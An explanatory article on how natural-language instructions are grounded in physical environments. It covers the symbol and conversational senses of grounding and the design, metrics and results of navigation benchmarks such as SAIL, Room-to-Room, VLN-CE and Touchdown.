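# Grounding natural-language instructions in physical environments: what Touchdown, ALFRED and related benchmarks measure

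## What it means to ground an instruction, and how a benchmark tests it

Grounding an instruction means connecting its words to the objects, places and actions they refer to in a particular environment. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study this with embodied agents, which are systems that perceive an environment from a position inside it and act there, either in simulation or as a robot. They compare these agents on benchmarks, which supply instructions, environments to carry them out in, and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The environments range from city streets in Touchdown to simulated household rooms in ALFRED.

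To carry out the command "put the mug by the sink", a robot has to find what the words refer to. "The mug" suggests that the speaker has one mug in mind, so if three stand on the table, the robot needs another clue, such as an earlier remark or a pointing hand. "By the sink" names a region with vague edges, which presumably covers the counter next to the basin and probably excludes the floor below it. The robot then has to choose actions, most of which the command leaves out. It must look for the mug, go to it, grasp it, carry it and let go, and if the mug is in a cupboard, it must also open the door. Finally, it has to recognise when the job is done, or it will stop too early or carry on moving things.

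Francis, Kitamura and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning*, treat such tasks as planning problems. A problem has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal state, and a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The agent has no full description of either state, so it must estimate them from what it has seen and read so far, which the survey writes as s_t = f(v_1, …, v_t, l_1, …, l_t), where v stands for visual inputs, l for language inputs and t for the current step. In the kitchen, the images show where the mug is now, but only the sentence gives its destination.

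### Two senses of grounding

The term comes from an older question about how symbols get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more unknown words, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer program was in the same position, because the interpretation of its symbols comes from people rather than from the program.

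Harnad's proposed solution was to build meaning up from perception. A system would form internal analogues of the patterns that objects produce in its senses, and would learn to detect, say, horses by the features that reliably separate them from everything else. The word "horse" would attach to that learned detector, and other words could then get their meaning from combinations of words grounded this way.

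Philosophers still disagree about what would solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's scheme ties one internal representation to another and leaves open how either connects to the world. They argue that some language models trained only on text may have the right connection anyway, through their causal history, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that the models get around the problem by borrowing text from people whose words are already grounded. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, where they traced a mechanism inside such models that gathers information about the described surroundings and uses it to predict words. An instruction-following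 benchmark can't settle this dispute, because it measures whether an agent completes a task, such as moving the right mug, and both sides could accept the same score.

Psychologists who study conversation use "grounding" in a different sense. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara answers "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she say no. On their account, Alan had not yet asked his question when he first uttered it, because asking requires both people to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Grounding is the joint process of reaching that belief. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant reply, or continued attention.

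Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, call Harnad's kind perceptual grounding and the conversational kind collaborative grounding, and show how a single request can involve both. Using a model by the psychologist Herbert Clark, they distinguish four levels at which a listener can fail: attending to the speaker, hearing the words, recognising what the speaker means, and taking up the proposed action. Each level has its own clarifying question. For the mug, these might be "Are you talking to me?", "What did you say?", "The red one or the blue one?" and "Left or right of the tap?" Success at one level is evidence of success at the earlier ones, so if the listener puts the correct mug by the sink, the speaker can usually conclude that the listener was attending, heard the words and recognised what was meant.

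*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) points out that language-processing research usually uses "grounding" to mean linking language to some outside context, such as images. Work on embodied agents usually uses it the same way. The conversational sense also has benchmarks, including *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). But the two senses are hard to separate in a shared kitchen. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that speakers may connect the same word to the world in different ways, so they have to negotiate what it refers to. For example, one person may call an object a mug while another calls it a cup, and an agent that can't ask has to guess which object is meant.

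### The five parts of a benchmark

A grounding benchmark has to specify the environment, the source of the instructions, what the agent observes, which actions it can take, and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change which ability is tested, even if the command is still "put the mug by the sink".

The environment determines how much information an agent needs from an instruction. In a kitchen with one mug and one clear surface, an agent could succeed using the noun alone, or even without it. If there is a second mug, the agent needs a fuller referring expression (a phrase meant to pick out a particular object), such as "the red mug". If the mug could be in a closed cupboard, the task also tests whether the agent can search for it.

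Instructions can come from a template or from people. If a program generates every command by filling the gaps in "put the [object] by the [place]", an agent can learn where the gaps are and ignore the other words. People asked to describe the same task might write "stick that coffee cup next to where you wash up", and they also make mistakes and leave out steps.

What a benchmark tests may depend most on what the agent observes. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021) collects versions of existing tasks in which symbols replace images. In its text version of ALFRED, the agent receives a list of the items in the room, such as "cup 1" and "bottle 2". An agent that reads "cup 1" does not have to recognise a cup by sight, and much of the remaining work is matching one word to another. Symbols do not always make a task easier, though. For Touchdown, Zhong and colleagues replaced each street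 photograph with a grid of category labels, and a human expert succeeded only 61.5% of the time. One explanation they suggest is that the labels leave out things the instructions mention, such as colour.

Actions can range from whole commands chosen from a list to movements of a robot's joints. In the text version of ALFRED, the agent picks from a list of valid commands, often more than 50. If "put mug 1 on the counter" is on the list, the agent does not need to work out how to grasp the handle, and it can see from the list what is possible in the room. A robot arm has no such list, and it can fail by dropping the mug even after identifying the right mug and the right spot.

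Finally, the test of success determines which mistakes count. A benchmark might check the mug's final position, whether the agent stopped near the sink, or whether its route resembled a person's. An agent standing at the sink with the mug still in its hand would pass some of these tests and fail others. In their main variant of Touchdown, Zhong and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent passes the goal. The original requires the agent to stop there, so it also tests whether the agent can recognise that it has arrived.

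### Scores, splits and shortcuts

An episode is one attempt at one instruction, from the starting state until the agent stops or runs out of permitted steps. The success rate is the share of episodes that pass the benchmark's test. Some benchmarks also give partial credit by splitting a task into goal conditions, which are facts that must hold at the end, such as "the mug is on the counter" and "the mug is clean". Many benchmarks supply demonstrations for training, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions that complete a task.

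Researchers usually report separate scores for test episodes in places that appeared in the training data (the seen split) and in new places (the unseen split). The difference between the two scores indicates how much the agent relies on memorising particular rooms. The wording of the instructions can also be new, whether or not the places are. Zhong and colleagues test the text version of ALFRED on both new instructions and new room layouts, but in their Touchdown split, which follows the original, only the instructions are guaranteed to be new.

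An agent can still score well on an unseen split without using the words of the instruction. Suppose the correct action is to take the mug to the sink in 80 of 100 test episodes and to a shelf in the other 20. An agent that ignores the instruction and always heads for the sink scores 80%. It is using a shortcut, a regularity in the data that lets an agent succeed without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Testing in new kitchens would not expose the shortcut, because mugs tend to go to sinks there too.

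The usual check is a single-modality baseline, a model trained and tested without the language or without the images. If the version without language reaches 80% in the example above, a full model's 82% is much less impressive. A low baseline score is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the full model connects the right words to the right objects, since the model may be combining words and images in some cruder way.

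Amin and Rayz (2024), in *Embodied Language Learning*, observe that researchers mostly assess grounding indirectly, through task scores, although models can learn tasks from accidental patterns in their training data. Francis and colleagues report doubts about whether navigation models really link what they see to what they read. Benotti and Blackburn describe how people infer from a correct action that the listener understood. This inference works between people because a listener rarely does the requested thing for some unrelated reason, but a trained agent may well do so.

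### From SHRDLU to SAIL

Programs that follow instructions in a simulated place are much older than benchmarks for them. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described the system now known as SHRDLU, which took typed English commands and moved toy blocks, pyramids and the contents of a box around a simulated table. It had a vocabulary of about 200 words and no camera. It started with a complete record of every object's size, shape, colour and location, which Winograd assumed some robot eye had already supplied.

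Within this small world, SHRDLU handled much of what the mug command involves. When told to pick up a big red block, it first moved a green one out of the way, though the command did not include that step. When told to "grasp the pyramid" when there were three, it replied that it did not know which one was meant. It also used the scene to resolve ambiguous grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box, and the program chose the second reading because only that one matched the current scene.

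Harnad's complaint applies fully to SHRDLU, since Winograd had programmed the link between the word "block" and a block. Winograd's evidence was also a sample dialogue of more than forty exchanges, with no success rate and no test on commands from strangers, which later researchers would find hard to compare with other results.

For *Walk the Talk*, MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006) collected route instructions and tested whether people could follow them. Later work calls the collection SAIL. Six people explored three virtual buildings, each with forty locations, until they could find their way around efficiently. They then typed 786 texts from memory, each giving directions between two named places. Another 36 people tried to follow the directions, and six of them attempted each text. The destinations were unmarked, so followers had to decide when to stop. They succeeded if they finished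 at the intended place.

After removing empty, duplicate and practice entries, MacMahon and colleagues compared people with their own program, MARCO, on 682 instructions. They were mainly interested in steps that the directions leave out. "Take the blue path to the chair" is a single action if the blue path lies straight ahead. If the path runs to the side, the follower must turn first, and if it is out of sight, the follower must look for it. They ran MARCO with and without the ability to infer unstated turns and walks, and grouped the results by how highly the human followers had rated the directions.

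| Mean rating of the directions (1 to 6) | People | MARCO | MARCO, stated actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 69% | 61% | 28% |
| Up to 2.5 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 46% | 36% | 7% |
| 3.5 to 5 | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| Above 5 | 85% | 84% | 46% |

Even on the best directions, MARCO's successes fell by almost half when it carried out only what the text stated. This is good evidence that following instructions takes more than decoding sentences. The near tie with people in the bottom row is weaker evidence, because people and MARCO did different tasks. People saw rendered corridors, while MARCO received lists of symbols such as "Cement, Easel, Cement, Butterfly", so it never had to recognise an easel. It also started from grammatical analyses that people had checked by hand, which can help a lot. MacMahon and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a robot in a model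 town reached the goal on 63% of routes when people had translated the directions into its commands, but on 14% when the translation was automatic.

SAIL had therefore introduced human-written instructions and a measurable goal, but its agent received lists of symbols and did not have to interpret images. Later datasets replaced the symbols with photographs: Room-to-Room used panoramas of house interiors, and Touchdown used Google Street View images of New York. In *Touchdown*, Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018) argue that real images make vision harder and also change what people write. People describing a virtual corridor can mention a few floor patterns, wall hangings and pieces of furniture, while people describing a street can mention fenced playgrounds, flags and the flow of traffic. Touchdown's instructions came from 224 paid online workers, compared with six writers for SAIL. They average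 108 words and have a vocabulary of 5,625, compared with about 35 words and a vocabulary of 587 for SAIL.

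## Room-to-Room: reaching the goal versus following the route

In Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the benchmark and gave the task its usual name. One instruction is to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway, and wait by some moose antlers on the wall. An agent that reaches the antlers by a different staircase also succeeds, because the benchmark checks only where the agent stops. Later researchers built new datasets and scores to test whether agents follow such directions or merely find the goal.

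### Viewpoints, routes and the three-metre rule

The images come from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramas from 90 buildings, including houses, offices, hotels and churches. Neighbouring panoramas are about 2.25 m apart, and the agent can stand only at these viewpoints. Anderson and colleagues built a graph that links two viewpoints if they are at most 5 m apart with no obstacle between them. To move, the agent picks a linked viewpoint in its field of view and jumps there, so it can't bump into a table or stop halfway through a door.

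To make a route, the researchers picked a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between them. They kept paths of at least 5 m with four to six links, which gave 7,189 routes averaging 10 m. Paid online workers viewed each route in a 3D display and wrote directions for "a smart robot". The researchers told them that the robot had to reach the goal but did not need to follow the exact path. Each route has three sets of directions, for a total of 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words.

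An episode succeeds if the agent chooses to stop less than 3 m from the goal, measured along the graph. This allows an error of about one viewpoint. Anderson and colleagues did not score the route because many instructions do not specify one.

People given the same views and directions succeeded 86.4% of the time in unseen buildings. The first trained agent succeeded 20.4% of the time, and an agent that picked a random heading and tried to move forward five times succeeded 13.2% of the time. The random agent did this well partly because the routes are similar in length. The trained agent also did much worse in unfamiliar buildings, succeeding in 38.6% of validation episodes in seen buildings and 21.8% in unseen ones.

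### Success weighted by path length

A success rate gives full credit to an agent that wanders through the whole house before stopping at the goal. In 2018 Anderson and another group of colleagues proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), which reduces the credit for detours:

SPL = average over episodes of S × L / max(P, L)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and P is the length of the route the agent took. If the shortest route is 10 m and the agent reaches the goal after 15 m, it scores 10/15, or 0.67. If it fails the next episode, it scores 0, and its average over the two episodes is 0.33.

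The formula compares the agent's route with the shortest one, which may differ from the route the instruction describes. In Room-to-Room, the instruction describes the shortest route, so an agent that heads efficiently for the goal will usually appear to be following directions. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of the instruction such an agent needs. In unseen buildings, the agent succeeded in 41.1% of episodes with the full instruction, 22.2% with only the last five tokens (roughly, words), and 13.0% with no words at all. About a third of the instruction's benefit therefore came from its last few words, which usually describe where to stop.

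### Scoring the route itself

To separate the described route from the shortest one, Jain and colleagues built Room-for-Room from the existing data. They joined pairs of routes where one ended near the start of the other, adding a short connecting path where necessary, and put one instruction after the other. In unseen buildings, the resulting routes average 20.2 m, while the shortest paths from start to goal average 10.1 m. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) describes agents that assume the correct route is a shortest path, but it has to drop that assumption for Room-for-Room. The joined instructions can be odd. In one example, the agent must go out of a door and wait, then turn around and enter a bedroom.

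Jain and colleagues also proposed a score called coverage weighted by length score (CLS). For each viewpoint r on the described route R, it uses the distance d(r, P) to the nearest viewpoint on the agent's path P. With D as the success distance of 3 m, the coverage is

PC = average over r in R of exp(−d(r, P) / D)

A viewpoint that the agent visited contributes 1, and one that it missed by 3 m contributes 0.37. The second part compares the length of the agent's path with the length one would expect for that much coverage, E = PC × length(R):

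LS = E / (E + |E − length(P)|)

CLS = PC × LS

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed an alternative that takes account of order. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs the viewpoints of the two paths in sequence. The first must go with the first and the last with the last, and every viewpoint needs at least one partner, but one viewpoint can have several. DTW is the total distance between partners in the cheapest such pairing. With n viewpoints on the described route, the normalised score is

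nDTW = exp(−DTW / (n × D))

Suppose four viewpoints, in a hall, a kitchen, a dining room and a study, are at the corners of a square with 4 m sides, in that order. Two agents start in the hall with the instruction "Go through the kitchen and the dining room, and stop in the study." One takes the described route, which is 12 m long, and the other goes straight to the study, 4 m away.

The second agent visits the hall and the study and misses the other two rooms by 4 m each. Its coverage is (1 + 0.26 + 0.26 + 1) / 4 = 0.63, so the expected length is 0.63 × 12 = 7.6 m. It walks 4 m, which gives a length score of 7.6 / (7.6 + 3.6) = 0.68 and a CLS of 0.43. For nDTW, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches the kitchen with the hall and the dining room with the study. That distance is 8 m, so the score is exp(−8/12) = 0.51.

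| Score | Described route (12 m) | Straight to the study (4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| SPL | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CLS | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| nDTW | 1.00 | 0.51 |

SPL ranks the two agents in the wrong order if the aim is to follow the instruction. The route scores rank them correctly, though 0.51 is a high score for an agent that skipped everything between the start and the goal. Ilharco and colleagues found that even random walks in Room-to-Room average 0.28 on nDTW and 0.29 on CLS.

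The two route scores differ most when order matters. Suppose the instruction is to go around the whole square and return to the hall, and the agent goes around backwards. It visits every viewpoint and walks the right distance, so its CLS is a perfect 1.00, while its nDTW is 0.34. Ilharco and colleagues point out that an agent asked to collect a newspaper at the front door and leave it in the bedroom would fail if it visited them in reverse. SPL is useless for a round trip, because the shortest route from the hall to the hall is zero and any agent that moves scores zero. (Touchdown's edit-distance metric does compare routes, but it treats a path just beside the described one as harshly as a distant one.)

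Neither CLS nor nDTW requires the agent to reach the goal. Ilharco and colleagues recommend SDTW as a single summary score, which equals nDTW if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. They checked these scores against the judgments of nine people, who saw sets of one blue path and five orange ones on an artificial grid. The raters imagined telling a robot to take the blue path, then ranked the orange ones by which they would prefer it to take. Leaving out ties, nDTW matched the rankings better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46, and SDTW matched them better than SPL in 219 and worse in 17. The comparison with SPL is less impressive than it looks, because the raters were judging a robot that had been told to take the blue path. In a real building, a person who only wants the robot to reach the study may prefer a shorter route.

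The choice of score also affects what agents learn. Jain and colleagues trained one agent with rewards for getting closer to the goal, and another with a reward for success plus CLS. On Room-to-Room the two performed about equally. On Room-for-Room in unseen buildings they diverged:

| Agent's reward | Success | SPL | CLS | CLS with only the last five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
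| Reaching the goal and following the route | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 25.3% |

Removing nearly the whole instruction did not change how well the goal-rewarded agent kept to the route. Its success rate fell from 28.6% to 23.4%, so it did use some of the earlier text, but apparently to find the goal rather than to follow the route. The other agent followed the route much better and depended more on the instruction, but the goal-rewarded agent had the higher SPL.

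### Room-Across-Room: more languages and a record of what the speaker saw

Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) made new indirect routes for *Room-Across-Room* instead of joining old ones. For each route, they chose a sequence of rooms without repeats, then took the shortest path through those rooms in order. As a result, 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest way to the goal, but none returns to a room it has already left. This makes them easier to describe than many Room-for-Room routes.

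The dataset has about 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Native speakers wrote them from scratch, because languages describe space and time differently and a translation could hide those differences. Ku and colleagues also asked the speakers to help followers stay on the path. In a hand count on 25 routes, 84% of the US English instructions included a check on the follower's situation, such as "you are in the balcony area", compared with 8% in Room-to-Room. Allocentric descriptions, which locate one object relative to another, appeared in 76% of the US English instructions, compared with 20% in Room-to-Room.

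The speakers talked while moving through the simulated building, and the software recorded their position and the direction of their view. They transcribed their own recordings, and the software matched each word to the moment they said it. If a speaker mentions "a grey colored ball", a researcher can look up what was on the screen at that moment. This is much more detailed than a route paired with a paragraph, although it identifies only a view that probably contains the ball, not the ball itself.

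Other annotators listened to the directions and tried to follow them, which produced a second record of words matched to views. These followers succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.4% in Room-to-Room. Some of the difference may come from filtering, since Ku and colleagues replaced failed attempts with successful ones where they could and sent routes back for new directions if two followers failed.

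### Continuous movement and robots that fall over

All of these datasets still let the agent jump between viewpoints. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved the task into continuous 3D buildings, creating the benchmark now known as VLN-CE. The agent moves forward 25 cm, turns by a fixed angle, or stops, so a 10 m route takes 40 forward moves plus the turns, instead of four to six jumps. The agent also loses the navigation graph, which gave it a map of which places connect, a guaranteed way of reaching the next place, and exact knowledge of its own position. Krantz and colleagues found much lower scores than on the graph and suggested that this help had inflated the earlier results.

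Many later systems regain some of the help by building their own graph. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one group that added a program to propose nearby points to walk to, so that a model designed for the graph could choose among them. Success in unseen buildings rose from 36% to 44%.

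VLN-CE still leaves out some physical difficulties, since its agent has no legs and can't fall. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested how much this matters by running existing systems in a physics simulation with a humanoid, a four-legged and a wheeled robot. They used the Room-to-Room instructions and buildings, repaired holes in the scanned floors, and excluded every episode with stairs because the walking software could not handle them reliably. This left 1,347 episodes in unseen buildings. Besides the usual scores, they counted how often a robot fell or got stuck.

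Systems trained in VLN-CE lost 34% of their success rate, in relative terms, when they moved to the physical setting. The best of them without further training was NaVid, a video-and-language model with 7 billion parameters, which succeeded in 22.4% of episodes on the humanoid and fell in 8.6%. A much smaller model called CMA succeeded in 16.0% and fell in 15.1%. The researchers then compared CMA's success across bodies, before and after adding training data from all three robots. They included an idealised humanoid that glides instead of walking:

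| Body | Trained on VLN-CE data | With data from all three robots added |
|---|---|---|
| Gliding humanoid | 21.7% | 32.6% |
| Walking humanoid | 16.0% | 26.9% |
| Four-legged robot | 4.7% | 23.8% |
| Wheeled robot | 11.0% | 20.0% |

Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the collapse on the four-legged robot mainly to its camera, which is only about half a metre above the floor. Dim lighting also lowered success rates, from 22.4% to 9.9% for NaVid but only from 18.8% to 17.4% for a version of CMA trained in the physics simulation. The CMA model was probably less affected because it also uses depth measurements, while NaVid relies on colour images alone.

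The instructions were the same for every robot, so harder language can't explain these differences. Some failures, such as a robot tripping on its way to the right room, have little to do with grounding. Others are arguably failures of grounding, since a system that recognises a piano from head height but not from knee height has learned a rather fragile connection between the word and the object. A success rate does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, so researchers also need data on falls and collisions, and the results of camera tests.

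### The best specialised results in 2026

In the survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues, the highest success rate on Room-to-Room's unseen test buildings by July 2026 was 85%, close to the human figure of 86.4%. It came from SRDF, a method for producing training data in which one model writes instructions for routes, a navigation model tests their quality, and the cycle repeats with retrained models. On VLN-CE the best system was CLASH, at 66%. JanusVLN, which turns images from a single camera directly into movements, reached 61%. These systems were built for navigation, but researchers have also tried general models such as GPT-6 Astra on VLN-CE.

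Some 2026 systems solve an easier or different problem. *NavOne* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the system a complete floor map and has it plan the whole route at once. The system succeeded in 47% of 1,003 single-floor episodes, with an SPL of 43%. This can't be compared directly with the 66% for CLASH, because the episodes differ. An earlier map-based method scored 45% on the full set of unseen validation episodes but 37% on the single-floor selection.

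Wang, Sheng and colleagues also ran CLASH and JanusVLN on a real wheeled robot, with 100 episodes each across ten places, including laboratories, cafés, homes and a garden. CLASH succeeded in 51% of episodes and JanusVLN in 22%. CLASH hit something in 7% of episodes and JanusVLN in 51%. But CLASH had a panoramic camera and a laser scanner for avoiding obstacles, so the test does not show which way of processing instructions is better.

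The instructions were also harder than in the simulator. Seventy of the 100 gave step-by-step directions, twenty stated an intention, such as being tired and wanting to go to the bed, and ten required the robot to turn back. CLASH succeeded on 35% of the intention instructions and none of the ten that required turning back, which implies about 63% on the step-by-step directions, close to its simulated score. The same calculation gives JanusVLN only about 21% on step-by-step directions. For CLASH, much of the apparent loss between simulation and reality may come from the different instructions.

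The researchers also applied a stricter test, in which the robot had to stop within 3 m of the target and in a place that matched the instruction. If the instruction was to stop once out of the door, a robot still inside the room failed, however close it was. CLASH's success rate dropped from 51% to 37%, so more than a quarter of its successes under the three-metre rule had ended in the wrong place. Even the stricter test checks only where the robot stops. One instruction sends the robot towards a refrigerator and then back to the living room. If the robot started in the living room, its final position could not show whether it had left.

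## Touchdown: street navigation and finding a described spot

Room-to-Room only requires an agent to stop in the right place, but Touchdown also requires it to point to a described spot there. The agent follows written directions through photographs of Manhattan streets, then marks where a teddy bear is hidden in the final scene. The bear does not appear in the picture the agent receives, so the agent has to rely on the description. In one example, it has to turn with the flow of traffic, go left at the first light and continue to a white building with many American flags, where the bear is in the stars of the first flag. Chen and colleagues named the benchmark after the bear, the unofficial mascot of Cornell University.

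### How the treasure hunt shaped the language

The environment consists of 29,641 Street View panoramas with 61,319 links between neighbours. A paid online worker started at one panorama and followed a route shown on an overhead map, writing directions along the way. At the end, the worker placed a virtual teddy bear and described its location. A second worker, who had the text but no map, then tried to find the bear.

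Chen and colleagues chose several of the rules to influence how people wrote the instructions. Every writer started facing north, whichever way the route went, so the instructions had to begin by explaining which way to face. Writers often did this by mentioning the flow of traffic or an object that should end up on the follower's right.

Each route was a stretch of 35 to 45 panoramas cut from a longer path between two randomly chosen panoramas. Most routes ended in the middle of a block, so writers usually had to mention something near the stopping point, such as the far end of a fenced playground, instead of writing "stop at the next corner".

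Writers also could not refer to any text in the images, including street names, shop names and house numbers. This ruled out directions that a follower could carry out just by reading signs. Instead of naming a shop, one writer described the grey columns between its windows and its blue sign with yellow trim.

Writers earned $0.60 per text, plus $0.25 if a follower found the bear. Followers earned $0.25, plus $0.10 for finding it. Both gained from clear directions, since the environment was so large that a follower was unlikely to find the bear by wandering. The researchers also wanted the scheme to discourage long-winded texts, although the only deterrent was the extra time they took to write.

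A follower had five clicks to hit the bear, and a click counted if it landed within 90 pixels, roughly the bear's size. If the first follower failed, a second tried, and if both failed, the researchers discarded the example. Of 11,019 texts, 80.1% passed with the first follower and another 9.0% with the second. Changes to Street View then eliminated some routes, leaving 9,326 examples.

Two more groups of workers prepared the data for separate tests. One group marked the bear's position in neighbouring panoramas, because a follower who stops a step early can often still see the right spot. The other split each text into directions and a description of the bear's location. The average text has 108 words, with about 90 in the directions, 30 in the location description, and some overlap between them.

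Each panorama with a marked position counts as a separate location example. Chen and colleagues give two totals, 27,575 in their introduction and 25,575 in their statistics. The second is probably correct, since it equals the sum of the training (17,880), development (3,836) and test (3,859) examples.

To find out what kind of language the hunt had produced, the researchers took 25 random texts each from Touchdown and Room-to-Room and counted how many contained certain features:

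| Feature | Room-to-Room | Touchdown, directions | Touchdown, bear's location | Touchdown, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between objects ("on top of the hydrant") | 5 | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Relation to the follower ("on your right") | 20 | 23 | 19 | 25 |
| Condition for acting ("until you see a school") | 7 | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| Check on the surroundings ("you should see a bridge") | 2 | 18 | 16 | 21 |
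| Reference back to something ("a building with a fence around it") | 8 | 15 | 22 | 22 |

Touchdown texts are almost four times as long, so they would contain more of everything even if the style were the same. References to distinct objects rise from 3.7 to 10.7 per text, less than the increase in length. But relations between objects rise from 0.2 to 2.9 per text, and checks on the surroundings from 0.1 to 1.8. These increases are too large to be explained by length and are probably due to the task's rules. Writers need to relate objects to each other to identify one point on one hydrant, but often don't need to when directing someone to the end of a hallway.

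### Scoring the walk

In the navigation task, the agent can move forward to the next panorama, turn left or right to face another street, or stop. An episode succeeds if the agent stops at the goal panorama or one directly linked to it. In Touchdown papers, "task completion" is the share of episodes that succeed.

Chen and colleagues also proposed success weighted by edit distance (SED), which compares the agent's route with the writer's:

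SED = average over episodes of S × (1 − lev(R, P) / max(|R|, |P|))

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. R is the list of panoramas on the writer's route, P is the list on the agent's route, and the vertical bars give the length of a list. The edit distance, lev(R, P), is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other.

Suppose the writer's route has 36 panoramas. The agent follows it except for one detour, where it passes through seven other panoramas instead of three on the route, for a total of 40. Turning the writer's route into the agent's takes three replacements and four insertions, an edit distance of 7. The agent scores 1 − 7/40 = 0.825 if it stops at the goal, but 0 if it stops two panoramas past it.

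SED suits the task better than path-length weighting, but it has added little information beyond the success rate. The best navigator in the original experiments had a success rate of 10.7% and an SED of 0.104, so its successful episodes averaged about 97% of the maximum score. Agents that reached the goal had nearly always taken the described route.

### Finding the bear with LingUNet

In the second task, spatial description resolution, the agent receives a full panorama and the description of the bear's location, and returns one point in the image. Accuracy is the share of examples in which that point falls within a given distance of the correct point. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for distances of 40, 80 and 120 pixels.

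Touchdown also measures consistency, which gives credit for a description only if the agent finds the spot in every panorama paired with it. One description places the bear on a red sign, with bikes parked in front of a garage. In one panorama, all four trained models found the sign. In another panorama with the same description, they all chose different red signs and ignored the garage. This counts as one success and one failure for accuracy, but as a single failure for consistency. The stricter score helps identify models that have matched "red sign" to whichever red sign stands out most.

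The most accurate model, LingUNet, turns the description into filters that it applies to the image. It works as follows:

1. An image network trained on ordinary photographs converts the panorama into a grid of 100 by 464 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers that describe the visual features of one patch.
2. A language network reads the description in both directions and averages its results into a single list of numbers, which LingUNet cuts into two halves.
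3. A learned layer turns each half into a filter, a table of 128 by 128 weights. Different descriptions therefore produce different filters.
4. Two image-processing layers, which are the same for every description, produce feature grids F₁ and F₂. LingUNet applies one filter to each grid, G₁ = K₁F₁ and G₂ = K₂F₂, which recombines the 128 numbers in every cell using the weights from the description.
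5. Further layers combine G₂ with G₁ and reduce each cell to a single score. LingUNet converts the scores into probabilities and chooses the most probable point.

As a simplified example, suppose one number in each cell measured how blue the patch was and another measured how red it was. A description of a blue tarp could produce a filter that strengthens the blue number and suppresses the red one, and a description of a red sign could do the reverse. During training, the researchers adjusted all the weights so that the final probabilities would form a small blob around the bear's true position.

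The filters work on one cell at a time, so information passes between neighbouring cells only in the layers that stay the same for every description. This may be why LingUNet often succeeded when the description mentioned a unique object, such as a fire hydrant, but did less well when it described how objects were arranged. One description put the bear on a light above a black doorway, with red brick on one side and green brick on the other. LingUNet highlighted the space above several doors but did not identify the right one.

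On the test set, LingUNet came within 80 pixels of the described spot in 34.6% of examples, while a random guess did so in 0.8%. Its consistency, the share of descriptions for which it came that close in every panorama tested, was only 14.6%.

### The 2019 results and the human score

When Chen and colleagues presented Touchdown at a conference in 2019, their best agents were far behind people on the full task:

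| Task | Best agent in 2019 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation alone | 10.7% | – |
| Location alone, within 80 pixels | 34.6% | – |
| Full task | 4.5% | 92% |

The full-task agent ran the best navigation model and then used LingUNet to find the bear, which it could not do if navigation ended on the wrong block. Its score was close to the product of the two models' separate scores, about 3.7%, so most of the loss came from navigation.

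The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do. It comes from 55 workers who had each completed more than 30 validation tasks, and it includes only examples that somebody had solved. The workers also had up to five clicks, while the agent had one guess. The 80.1% of texts that passed with the first follower is arguably a better estimate for an ordinary person with an ordinary text, but the gap between people and the agent is very large by either measure.

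### Retouchdown: making the photographs available

Other researchers at first found Touchdown hard to use because Google's terms did not allow its creators to distribute the photographs. The creators could share only numerical image features and the panoramas' IDs. Anyone who wanted the pictures had to download them from Street View, where Google periodically replaces them.

Replacing the panoramas can make the texts wrong. *Retouchdown* (Mehta, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the follower walks past two parked bicycles and a discarded couch, and the bear is on the seat of another parked bicycle. A photograph of the same street a month later would probably not show the couch or any of those bicycles. The public StreetLearn collection covered the same part of the city but shared only 710 panoramas with Touchdown, so it could not serve as a substitute.

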